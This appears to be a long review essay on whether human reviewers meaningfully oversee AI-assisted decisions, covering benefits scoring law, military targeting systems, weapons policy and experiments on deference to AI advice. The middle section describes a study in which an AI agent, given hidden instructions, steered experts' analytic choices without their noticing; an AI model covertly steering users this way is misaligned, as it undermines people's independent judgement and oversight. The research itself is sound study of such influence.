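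Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights stated in a report of 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", and that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. The committee also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, none of which is law. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on an independent view in the time available. Crick, who is chief scientific adviser at a British government department but wrote in a personal capacity, also points out that the person affected may not know that AI played any part. A claimant who does not know this has no reason to ask an officer to override the score, so the officer's power to do so is of little use to them.

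British public law also imposes a duty to inquire, whether or not a decision was automated. In 1976 the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had tried to make Tameside council go ahead with a reorganisation of its schools. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. This duty arguably applies to AI advice too, because an official who accepts a recommendation is still exercising the power. For the benefits officer, the right question is whether a freeze is justified, and a high score does not establish that it is. Reasonable steps might include finding out what the score measures and asking for two payslips.

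The duty has a low threshold, however. Judges largely let the public body decide how much to inquire, and normally intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought its inquiries sufficient. Officials may also rely on expert advisers, and a city could argue that a well-tested model counts as one. The best answer to that argument is a 2020 case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, although the Court of Appeal decided the point under equality law and not under the *Tameside* duty. The force had not checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the supplier would not disclose details of the training data. A human reviewed every match before officers acted on it, but the court found that this did not excuse the failure to check, partly because humans also misidentify people. By analogy, a city that buys a score produced by a secret method could not satisfy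 a duty to inquire by relying on its officers to review the score.

### Does requiring a human legitimise bad systems?

All these rules assume that a suitable person, properly placed, will improve the decision. Ben Green disputed this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which reviewed 41 policies. Green argued that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and their corrections may make the outcome worse. Green also argued that requiring oversight anyway gives false reassurance. It lets agencies adopt flawed or controversial systems on the ground that a human makes the final decision, and that person can be blamed when something goes wrong.

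Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must justify using one for the task at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan. Green does not conclude that governments should remove the person. In the benefits office, the city would have to test officers on files with known errors before signing the contract. If they missed most of the errors, the city could not cite their presence as a reason to buy the score.

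Catching errors is only one of the jobs a person overseeing a decision may have. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, lists several others, including justifying a decision, being accountable for it, slowing down a process that would otherwise run too fast, and acting as the point of contact for those affected. An officer who is poor at spotting a wrong score might still explain a decision to a frightened claimant. This is a good reason not to judge every overseer by error rates. But lawmakers then need to state which job they have in mind, because few officers have time for all of them and because institutions also find it useful to have someone take the blame.

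Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) is closer to Green's position. As Crick summarises it, the quality of oversight depends on the institution around the reviewer, including its incentives and capacity. On this view, the city should expect its officers to fail sometimes and arrange for others to check them. The Uber case offers a further reply to Green's objection. The appeal court could call the review symbolic only because the law made human involvement matter, which gave the drivers an extra argument. Green's objection is therefore strongest against policies that accept a human's presence as enough, and much weaker against rules that make an organisation prove what the human did. The newer British wording and the Dutch ruling both require such proof, but a claimant still has to discover the problem and go to court, usually after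 the harm.

### Military advice at machine speed

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, and a target has no opportunity to contest a recommendation. Civilians are protected mainly by the law of armed conflict, which obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a person advised by AI may lack the time to verify. Scarcity of time is inherent if it comes from the situation, and induced if it comes from superiors who expect people to keep pace with the machine.

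Amoroso and colleagues use nuclear early warning as an example of a decision for which time is inherently scarce. A missile usually takes less than thirty minutes from launch to impact, and in that time leaders would have to establish whether an attack is real and decide how to respond. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that processing sensor data faster will leave more time for deliberation. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. A system's average accuracy does not show whether a particular alert is correct. Machine-learning systems sometimes make bizarre perceptual errors that a human would not. It may also be hard to find out why a system issued an alert. Since a false alarm could start a nuclear war, somebody has to check each alert, which takes time. If software recognised a launch four minutes sooner but officers needed six minutes to verify it, leaders would have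 two minutes less to deliberate than before.

Even a very good detector would need this checking, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system assesses the data once a day and wrongly reports an attack once in 10,000 assessments. It will raise a false alarm about every 27 years, and if nobody attacks in that time, every alarm will be false. The law is unsettled on what follows if a state strikes back because it honestly but mistakenly believes it is under attack.

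People must also verify alerts from a conventional sensor network, so AI slows the decision only if its alerts are harder to check or if it replaces an easier method. If AI ran alongside the existing sensors as a second opinion, it might save time when the two agreed, but it would cause the most delay when they disagreed, which is also when the decision is hardest.

Amoroso and colleagues illustrate induced scarcity with Israel's war in Gaza, citing investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call that relied largely on anonymous sources. According to those reports, the Israeli military used systems called Habsora, Lavender and Where's Daddy to generate possible bombing targets, which human analysts then approved or rejected. One source said that output had risen from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Analysts described a process "like a factory" in which superiors judged them by how many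 targets they produced. Another source reported spending about twenty seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and describes its systems as tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently.

According to the reports, about 10 per cent of the people Lavender marked had little or no connection to a militant group. Checking the target's sex would have caught only the women among them. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice violated the duty to take precautions. They also conclude that, because commanders knew the error rate, it violated the rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and on proportionality. If the accounts are accurate, the conclusion about precautions is the stronger one. A known error rate does not by itself prove a violation, since human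 intelligence also produces errors. But the law requires whatever verification is feasible, and a commander who sets the quota can hardly argue that there was no time for more verification.

The distinction between inherent and induced scarcity of time therefore matters for responsibility. An Iron Dome operator has very little time because the rocket is already in the air, whereas an analyst reviewing a list of names usually has as long as the institution allows. The distinction can blur, though, because a commander may say that the enemy also uses AI and that slower decisions would get soldiers killed. If both sides reason this way, each side's speed puts pressure on the other, and neither can easily slow down alone.

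Time pressure also changes how people reason. Amoroso and colleagues draw on Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slower analysis, which people tend to do less of near a deadline. The analyst can see the list of targets but has to look for information that would count against a name, and so may treat the visible evidence as all there is. The machine's suggestion also acts as an anchor that keeps later judgements close to it. Career incentives favour approval too, because an analyst who wrongly overrides the system will take the blame personally, while one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the AI. These explanations are plausible, but they come from other settings and nobody has tested them on the analysts in question.

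Amoroso and colleagues propose interfaces that slow people down before high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training in what they call "reflective skepticism". These measures might help where the institution wants careful review. They would do little against a quota, because an analyst whose superiors count approvals will click through any pause as quickly as possible. A simpler remedy for the shortage of time that quotas create is for commanders to stop rewarding volume.

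### Can people exercise control in advance?

If people have no time for judgement during an operation, they might exercise it beforehand. Wood (2026) defends this position for weapons that nobody supervises after launch. One example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander would therefore keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still deployed. The commander can also rule out some mistakes before launch by limiting the weapon's range, explosive load and active time.

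Wood argues that requiring a human at the moment of each attack would amount to a disguised ban. It would rule out missile defences many armies already use, and cast doubt on long-range artillery, whose crews cannot see what happens as the shell lands. The control that matters, for Wood, is over the rules the weapon follows. Borrowing terms from Sean Welsh, Wood calls this the "policy loop" and distinguishes it from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries out those rules.

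Wood also criticises the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to relevant human reasons. An office thermostat does not respond to the risk that a visiting colleague will fall ill in the cold, yet its owner controls it and is at fault for forgetting the colleague. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to people and machine together. An owner who remembers the colleague and adjusts the thermostat satisfies the condition, and a commander who keeps the anti-tank weapon off farmland might also satisfy it.

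In another example, Wood argues that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control criminally. Article 36 would reply that it asked for control over attacks, and that where the bullets land matters to the people below. Limits set in advance meet this objection only as far as they make the outcome predictable. They do so quite well for tanks in an empty field, but much less well for a person in a city, because whether that person is a fighter or a civilian may depend on what they are doing that hour, which no sensor setting can capture.

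For the same reason, Wood's defence does not work for a rushed target list. Commanders could decide in advance that nobody may approve a name on the machine's recommendation alone, or that each name needs two independent sources. But if applying those rules takes judgement, the analyst still needs time to apply them. Wood also assumes that everyone acts in good faith, but an institution that rewards approvals can still end up with twenty-second reviews even if everyone in it means well. Advance limits look more promising in civilian offices. The council could decide, with plenty of time, that no household in rent arrears will face a freeze until someone has phoned them, which would leave every officer with one fewer judgement to make before Friday.

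### The American directive and the UN talks

American policy already leans towards Wood's view. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it is enough that a human assesses the environment and decides to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. Neither manual control nor a human in the loop is required. The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and interfaces they can readily understand.

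The directive covers only weapons, so software that recommends a target for a pilot to bomb can be exempt from its special review, even if the pilot adds nothing to the decision. A weapon that attacks only targets selected by an operator counts as semi-autonomous, regardless of how carefully the operator selected them.

That text dates from January 2023 and may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering a rewrite, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had ninety days to complete it. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the department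 has issued a new version.

Suppliers have also tried to set limits by contract. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in February and March 2026 after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use". If it succeeds, the requirement of human judgement will rest only on law and the department's own directive.

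International talks have moved in the same direction as American policy. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Wood suggests that some governments had come to find the older phrase too political. The change was also partly substantive. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that delegates faced the question of whether people may exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target. A later revision used the phrase "control and human judgment", and a United Nations transcript records Turkey saying that such references should not be read as requiring constant direct human control.

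At the November 2026 conference in Geneva, governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the weapons convention requires consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, as Jurist did in its headline.

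Even a successful negotiation might not have covered military decision aids, since the draft concerns weapons that identify and attack targets without human intervention. Amoroso and colleagues want a treaty that also covers them. They admit that political conditions are unfavorable, and suggest that governments start with their own military manuals. A manual could require that analysts have time to verify a recommendation before they approve it, and forbid commanders to judge analysts by how many recommendations they approve.

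## Do professionals keep their own judgement when an AI recommends?

An analyst who gets twenty seconds for each target has hardly any chance to form an independent view. Trained professionals with a manageable task and no quota are a better test of whether people can keep their own judgement. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) summarises such a test by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The experts formally decided what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence, but most of their choices followed a coin flip they knew nothing about. According to the paper, the usual assumption is that experts make these decisions while an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers.

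### A hidden coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect. They had about an hour to study data from a fictional farming cooperative using Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Some of the cooperative's members paid for an advisory service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend or discontinue it. According to *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), the board's criterion was a productivity rise of about 3 to 4 per cent, but the board did not define productivity.

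The analysts therefore had to make four decisions of their own, for which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

- **Outcome:** crop yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of operating cost.
- **Method:** comparing how enrolled farms changed over time with how other farms changed, or comparing the two groups directly after statistical adjustment.
- **Coverage:** the effect on enrolled farms, or on the whole membership.
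- **Weighting:** counting every farm equally, or in proportion to what it produces.

In each case, both options are defensible, but they can lead to opposite advice. Suppose three small farms each gain 6 per cent from the service, and one large farm, which grows twice as much as the three together, gains nothing. The average gain is 4.5 per cent if every farm counts equally, which is above the board's threshold, but only 2 per cent if farms are weighted by production, which is below it.

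For each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour on each of the four decisions and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts guessed that it had these instructions. Because the agent pushed otherwise similar analysts in randomly chosen directions, a consistent difference between their choices must come from the agent rather than the merits of the options.

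### What the coin decided

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time. A coin toss decided which side the agent took, so without any influence the figure would have been about 50 per cent. Analysts chose a given option roughly 14 per cent of the time when the agent opposed it and 86 per cent when the agent favoured it, a difference of 72 percentage points. About seven choices in ten would therefore have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

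The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller. The agent's preference for extending or discontinuing the service shifted recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With only one recommendation from each of fifty people, the result is compatible with anything from no effect to one about twice as large. But by then the agent had influenced the estimate on which the analysts based their recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations from the coin flips on the earlier decisions, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who leaves only the last decision to a person may therefore give that person very little control over the outcome.

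Analysts who had already taken a side when the agent disagreed with them switched 60 per cent of the time, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study. Almost all of this switching was due to the agent, whose preference accounted for 53 points. This suggests that the agent changed people's opinions as well as supplying opinions where they had none. But the agent had stated its view first on 77 per cent of decisions, so the 60 per cent figure probably rests on a few dozen cases at most.

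### Persuaded, or going along?

Deference means adopting an answer because the adviser gave it, so changing one's mind in response to a good argument does not count. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not establish whether the analysts deferred or were persuaded. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

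The German report's title, which translates as "experts follow the agent without noticing", claims more than these figures support. People who justify a choice usually give their reasons without naming the colleague who suggested it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Those who called the recommendation their own may have been partly right, since the agent's direct influence was weakest in those cases.

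The figures do show that written reasons are poor evidence of independent judgement. A reader of these justifications would have found sensible arguments and, in most cases, no sign that an AI had supplied them. The analysts' confidence would not have helped either, because those who followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendation as the others. This is a problem for the city in the benefits office example. If a court asks what its officers contribute, their written reasons are the obvious evidence, but an officer can take well-phrased reasons straight from the screen.

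Even if the analysts were sincerely persuaded, their choices would do badly on the tracking condition, because most of the choices changed with the coin toss while the data and the available arguments stayed the same. A defender of the analysts could use Kozlovski's point about reasons that do not settle a case to reply that an adviser's preference is then no worse a way of choosing than habit. That is partly fair, but the analyst or the board might have had their own preference if they had known there was a choice, and the agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose the other option.

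### How far these choices resemble moral ones

Research on over-reliance normally counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice, which requires a correct answer. The analysts' decisions had no correct answer, and neither does the officer's choice between telephoning a claimant and freezing the benefit, so an outsider cannot detect undue influence by looking for errors. Randomising advice shows how the advice changed decisions without anyone having to judge which choice was right.

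The analysts' decisions also depended partly on values. An analyst who weights farms by production judges the service by its effect on the total harvest, while one who counts farms equally judges it by its effect on the average farmer. An analyst may treat this choice as a technical setting, but a smallholder in the cooperative might call it a question of fairness. Similarly, a score's designer may not think of counting changes of address as a moral choice.

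The resemblance is limited, so the 86 per cent cannot serve as an estimate for moral decisions, which need their own experiments. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the task relatively low-stakes and "pretty value-neutral", and hypothesises that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and when the adviser's bias is closer to their own. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and probably few had strong feelings about hectares. People often bring convictions to a moral question, and they may know somebody whom the answer will hurt. An analyst can also learn from the agent about the strengths of a statistical method, whereas it is disputed whether anyone has comparable expertise about what is right.

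The number may not hold for ordinary data analysis, because the study used a single task with artificial data and hidden instructions made the agent take a side more consistently than it might have otherwise. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had begun, so the plan offers less protection against choices influenced by early results. The participants' expertise also varied. According to 凤凰网, 65 per cent had a postgraduate degree or more than six years' experience, and all had passed a test of causal inference, but KIberblick reports that almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less.

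### The same advice for everyone

In the experiment a coin flip set the agent's preferences, but the agent has preferences even when nobody sets them. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran it without instructions to take a side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Five decisions with two options each allow 32 combinations, so an agent that chose at random would produce any particular combination in about 3 per cent of runs.

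This uniformity could hide how uncertain a result is. Suppose a hundred analysts study the cooperative independently, and sixty recommend extending the service while forty recommend ending it. The board would learn that the answer depends heavily on the method of analysis. If all hundred use the same agent and most follow it, the board might see ninety reports in agreement and take this for strong evidence, even though the agreement would largely reflect one set of preferences.

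Lasser warns of a decision "monoculture" that is prone to catastrophic failure, and of the companies controlling the models gaining a power that nobody elected them to hold. Anthropic raises a related worry in a post about its survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, that AI's "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society. The same could happen in public administration if many cities bought one supplier's risk score. A claimant who moved to another city would then face the same preferences there, and a second officer's opinion on appeal would be less independent than it seemed.

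The two findings come from different agents, so it is uncertain how much uniformity would result in practice. The agent that influenced people was instructed to argue for a side, while the one with uniform preferences was not. An agent without such an instruction may state its preference more tentatively, which would weaken its influence. It may also write the code for its preferred option without first making a recommendation that the user could disagree with.

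### Why people defer

One explanation is that, on most decisions, the AI agent made its recommendation before the analyst had taken a position. Herdağdelen and colleagues think that many analysts had no opinion yet. KIberblick compares this with anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion. Amoroso and colleagues suspect the same effect in analysts who review targets. The Transmitter describes an experiment on anchoring in which researchers manipulated the prices on property listings. The prices influenced estate agents with years of experience as strongly as they influenced undergraduates, but although the students admitted this, the estate agents largely denied it.

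On 39 per cent of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. They may not have realised that they faced a judgement call, and the agent's fluent case for one option gave them little reason to look for another.

Baum and colleagues argued that an adviser's reasons should help in hiring. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this idea on a real selection task in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). They had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals for an innovation challenge on global health equity. One group worked unaided, another saw pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and a third saw recommendations with a written rationale.

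Both groups with AI made better decisions than the unaided group. Adding rationales made evaluators follow the advice more often, but their decisions were no better than with bare recommendations. Evaluators agreed more with rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the selection criteria, which suggests that they took a coherent rationale to be a correct one. Lane and colleagues also found signs that rationales may lead people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

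Press coverage has overstated this result. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes all 228 evaluators as experienced, whereas Harvard's summary counts 72 experts and 156 community screeners whom it calls non-experts. Overall, the study found that rationales failed to improve decisions, not that they made them worse. This is still a problem for Baum and colleagues' proposal, because a statement of reasons helps only people who check it against what they know, and a convincing statement may discourage them from checking.

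*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes how an AI's explanation can lead people to stop using what only they know. It defines unique human knowledge as private, tacit or local information that an AI system cannot observe or reliably infer. An officer may know that the local warehouse issues payslips late, but a convincing paragraph about irregular income could make that seem irrelevant. People may also avoid explanations. According to Harvard's account of Alex Chan's study of loan decisions, people gladly used AI predictions but were less willing to look at explanations when money and fairness conflicted.

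### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A person who doubts both options can also put off deciding. The officer, for example, might ask for two payslips first. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less likely to withhold judgement. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, and participants could choose not to answer.

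In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. When participants were not paid for accuracy, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers across the experiments from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent. Under the same condition, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it. Participants with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned answers that they knew or could have worked out.

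Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, so answering paid only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. When a reminder of this rule appeared with every question, people with access to the AI asked for its advice less often and declined to answer 8 per cent of the time instead of 2. People without AI who faced the same stakes declined 41 per cent of the time. The gap between the two groups was about as large when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested, as a risk score does.

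Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Several leading models often answered most of the same questions correctly, so someone used to those models had some reason to trust the answer. The experiments show that misplaced trust leads to mistakes, but not that the trust was unreasonable. People followed the advice less when money was at stake, even though it was no worse, and this is better evidence of carelessness.

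Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the extreme case "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an intuitive wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

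Shaw and Nave secretly varied whether the AI's answers were correct. Participants accepted wrong answers 80 per cent of the time, according to *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026). Those who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. From these results, Shaw and Nave propose that AI is a third system of thinking, alongside Kahneman's fast and slow ones. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments used puzzles with a single short answer, which is a narrow basis for so broad a claim, but they do show that people will skip a check they could have done in a few seconds.

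### When following the adviser is sensible

If an adviser is usually better than the person it advises, deferring to it will often improve results. The evaluators with GPT-4 did better than those without it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment in which bank customers were more likely to follow investment advice from a banker working with AI than advice from AI alone. This greater reliance left them financially better off. In the farming study, adopting a defensible option did not make the analysts less accurate, even if they did not choose it themselves.

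The farming study cannot show whether AI users made fewer mistakes overall than they would have made without AI. Its comparison group of 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, and may have differed from the rest in skill or confidence. The group is also so small that one person can change its error rate substantially. If two members made a serious error, the rate would be 18 per cent, and a third would raise it to 27. A difference in error rates, in either direction, would therefore be weak evidence about the value of following the agent.

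An aid can also improve average performance while making the most skilled professionals worse. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. A hospital that looked only at the average could miss this decline in the readers it would most want to catch the aid's mistakes.

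The experiments with film questions and puzzles can show that deference makes people worse off, because the questions have right answers. But their advisers were designed to make mistakes, so the experiments cannot show how often following advice does harm in ordinary use. The innovation study comes closest to ordinary work and separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of its rationale. Its measure of quality is less reliable, since people have to judge which proposals are promising. The farming study has no measure of quality for its judgement calls, but it gives the clearest evidence of who made them, which is often more important to know for moral decisions. A city might accept a machine deciding how to estimate incorrect payments, but it has more reason to object if the machine also decides, without anyone noticing, how much a family's rent should count.

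### What the researchers recommend

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should make decision points visible during the work, and that users should state their own assumptions. An agent could also give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering its own. Turner thinks a user can partly achieve this with a file of standing instructions for the agent to point out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. These remedies fit the mechanisms because they put the person's view first and show that an alternative exists. The farming study did not test them, so evidence on whether they work has to come from other experiments.

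A professional's signature on a recommendation has traditionally counted as evidence that they judged the case independently. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that this evidence is becoming less reliable, and they want organisations to decide which decisions need a person's own judgement and to set aside time for them. In the benefits office, the city could hide the score until the officer has read the file and written a provisional view. That would take several of the twelve minutes available for each file, so the city would probably have to reserve it for cases where someone could lose their home because of a freeze.

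## Does AI advice change people's moral judgements?

The analysts who studied the farming cooperative followed an AI agent on choices that depended partly on values, though few of them would have called those choices moral. In experiments on openly moral questions, AI advice also changed people's answers, by about as much as human advice did. Whether this harms moral reasoning depends on whether good reasons persuade people or they merely defer to the adviser, and most of the experiments can't show which.

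### Contradictory advice on the trolley problem

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it, although only the wording of the question had changed (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023).

Each of the study's 1,851 US participants saw one of these answers alongside a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger. Some participants learned that the advice came from an AI chatbot, while others read that it came from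 a moral adviser.

In both versions of the dilemma, participants found the sacrifice more acceptable when the advice favoured it, and in the bridge version the advice could reverse the majority view. Naming the chatbot as the source made little difference.

Afterwards, 80 per cent of participants said that they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements participants said they would have made without it differed between the groups almost as much as their actual judgements did. Because the advice was randomly assigned, those judgements should have been similar in every group if people could discount the advice. Participants were therefore underestimating its influence.

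The analysis covers only the 767 people who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. Krügel and colleagues set this rule beforehand, and it makes sense for studying advice that people noticed. But it leaves out inattentive readers, whom the advice probably influenced less, so the effect on everyone who saw the advice may have been smaller.

Krügel and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT threatens to corrupt moral judgement, partly because it contradicted itself. A consistent adviser would avoid that objection but would push everyone in the same direction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous ethical dilemmas became more utilitarian, or more favourable to the best overall result, from one version to the next. A software update could therefore change the moral advice that many people receive without their noticing.

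### AI advisers compared with human ones

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, compared AI and human advice in four studies. Some used sacrificial dilemmas like the trolley problem, with advice that was either utilitarian or deontological (based on duties such as not killing). Others used everyday conflicts between self-interest and other people's interests.

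| Study | Task | Effect of the advice | What influenced the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine sacrificial dilemmas of varying difficulty | Deontological advice increased deontological choices | Utilitarian advice had little effect |
| 2 | Twenty everyday dilemmas | Altruistic and egoistic advice both changed decisions | Whether the dilemma involved someone socially close or distant |
| 3 | Both types of dilemma, with advice from an AI and a human at once | People mostly followed the advisers when they agreed | When they disagreed, the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed |
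| 4 | Both types of dilemma, with a decision before and after the advice | Opposing advice made people much less likely to keep their first decision | Utilitarian choices in sacrificial dilemmas were especially unstable, as were everyday decisions |

AI and human advice did not differ meaningfully in their influence in any of the four studies. The fourth study provides the best evidence on whether people change their minds, because its participants had already taken a position.

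Wolff concludes that people use moral advice as a heuristic, a shortcut that saves effort, whoever provides it. In the fourth study, people were more likely to revise a decision if they found the advice helpful. But they may have found it helpful because it mentioned something they had overlooked, rather than because it saved them effort.

Research with other groups also finds that AI and human advisers have similar influence. Ikeda's *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024) reports two studies, with 1,925 participants in total, in which ChatGPT's advice and expert advice had similar effects on decisions. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to influence. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, regardless of how much they trusted AI. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military cadets, utilitarian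 advice raised the median judgement from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, and human and robot advisers had similar effects.

The cadets' response conflicts with Wolff's first study, in which utilitarian advice had little effect. Military training may make people more willing to weigh lives against each other, but the studies also used different dilemmas, which could explain the discrepancy. The experiment by Krügel and colleagues can't resolve it, because all their participants received advice. Those given opposite advice made different judgements, but the results don't show which advice was responsible.

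*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people expect AI to be more utilitarian than humans and trust it less for that reason. A city therefore could not take its benefits officers' scepticism about the risk score as evidence that the score has little influence on them.

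### Would people choose ethical advice from an AI?

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Wharton School researchers Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) examined whether people want such advice. They used twenty dilemmas that readers had sent to "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave the AI model GPT-4 one example of Appiah's style and had it write alternative replies.

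In a pilot study, members of the public, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy judged the replies without knowing who had written them. They rated the two sources as about equally useful. When they had to choose, they preferred the AI's reply 57 per cent of the time. The preference was clear only among the public, who chose the AI's reply 59.6 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

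The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and preferred to get advice from an AI rather than a human expert in 27.4 per cent of cases. The second group read a reply from each, with the sources labelled, and chose the AI's in 46.8 per cent of cases. The third group read the same replies without labels and chose the AI's in 53.7 per cent of cases.

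The experiment does not fully support the conclusion in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that people trust AI advice more as they see more of it. The first group said whose advice they would want, while the other two said which reply was more useful, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this change of question may explain part of the rise in preference for AI advice. The other two groups answered the same question, so comparing them avoids this problem. They chose the AI replies about seven percentage points less often when the replies were labelled as AI. *A moral Turing test* (2026) similarly found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed to be human, whether or not a human had written them.

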